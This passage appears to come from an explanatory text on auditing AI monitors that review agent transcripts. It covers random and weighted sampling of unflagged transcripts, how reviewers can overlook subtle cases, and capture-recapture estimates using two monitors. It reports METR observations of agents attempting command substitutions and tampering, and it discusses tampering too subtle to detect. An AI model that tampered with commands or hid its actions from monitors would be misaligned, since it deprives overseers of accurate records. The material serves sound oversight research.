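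Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts can reveal some of the misses, but it takes a long time when misses are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 20 of the 9,425 that the monitor did not flag were bad. A reviewer who read 100 unflagged transcripts at random would have a 19% chance of finding at least one bad one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 1,300, which would take 13,000 hours if each were as long as the constructed transcript.

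She can save time by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold for an alert. If she reads transcript i with probability πᵢ, she can estimate the total number of missed bad transcripts as

Σᵢ 1/πᵢ,

summed over the bad ones she finds. Suppose she reads one in ten of the 500 transcripts just below the threshold and one in a hundred of the other 8,925, about 139 in total. Each bad transcript from the first group counts as ten, and each from the second counts as a hundred. One find in the second group would dominate the estimate, so she should publish its uncertainty too.

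Random samples are more informative when the conduct is common. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agent runs, a small part of the data, and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. That is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 48%. Searching for striking passages could not have produced this estimate, because those passages would not have been a random sample.

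The cases that reviewers find may also be unusually obvious. All the successful command substitutions that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. Subtler ones could have escaped notice, and METR acknowledges that sufficiently successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript. But it argues that agents capable of hiding their tampering completely would probably have left some intermediate attempts, and it found none. That argument is reasonable for a large group of agents that experimented in the open, but it would be weaker for a single agent that succeeded on its first attempt.

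A second monitor can also help estimate misses. If reviewers confirm n₁ offences from one monitor and n₂ from another, with m in common, and the monitors find offences independently, the total number of offences is about n₁n₂/m. With 40 and 30 confirmed offences and 20 in common, the estimate is 60. The monitors found 50 different offences, so both missed about 10. But two language models probably overlook many of the same subtle offences, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.
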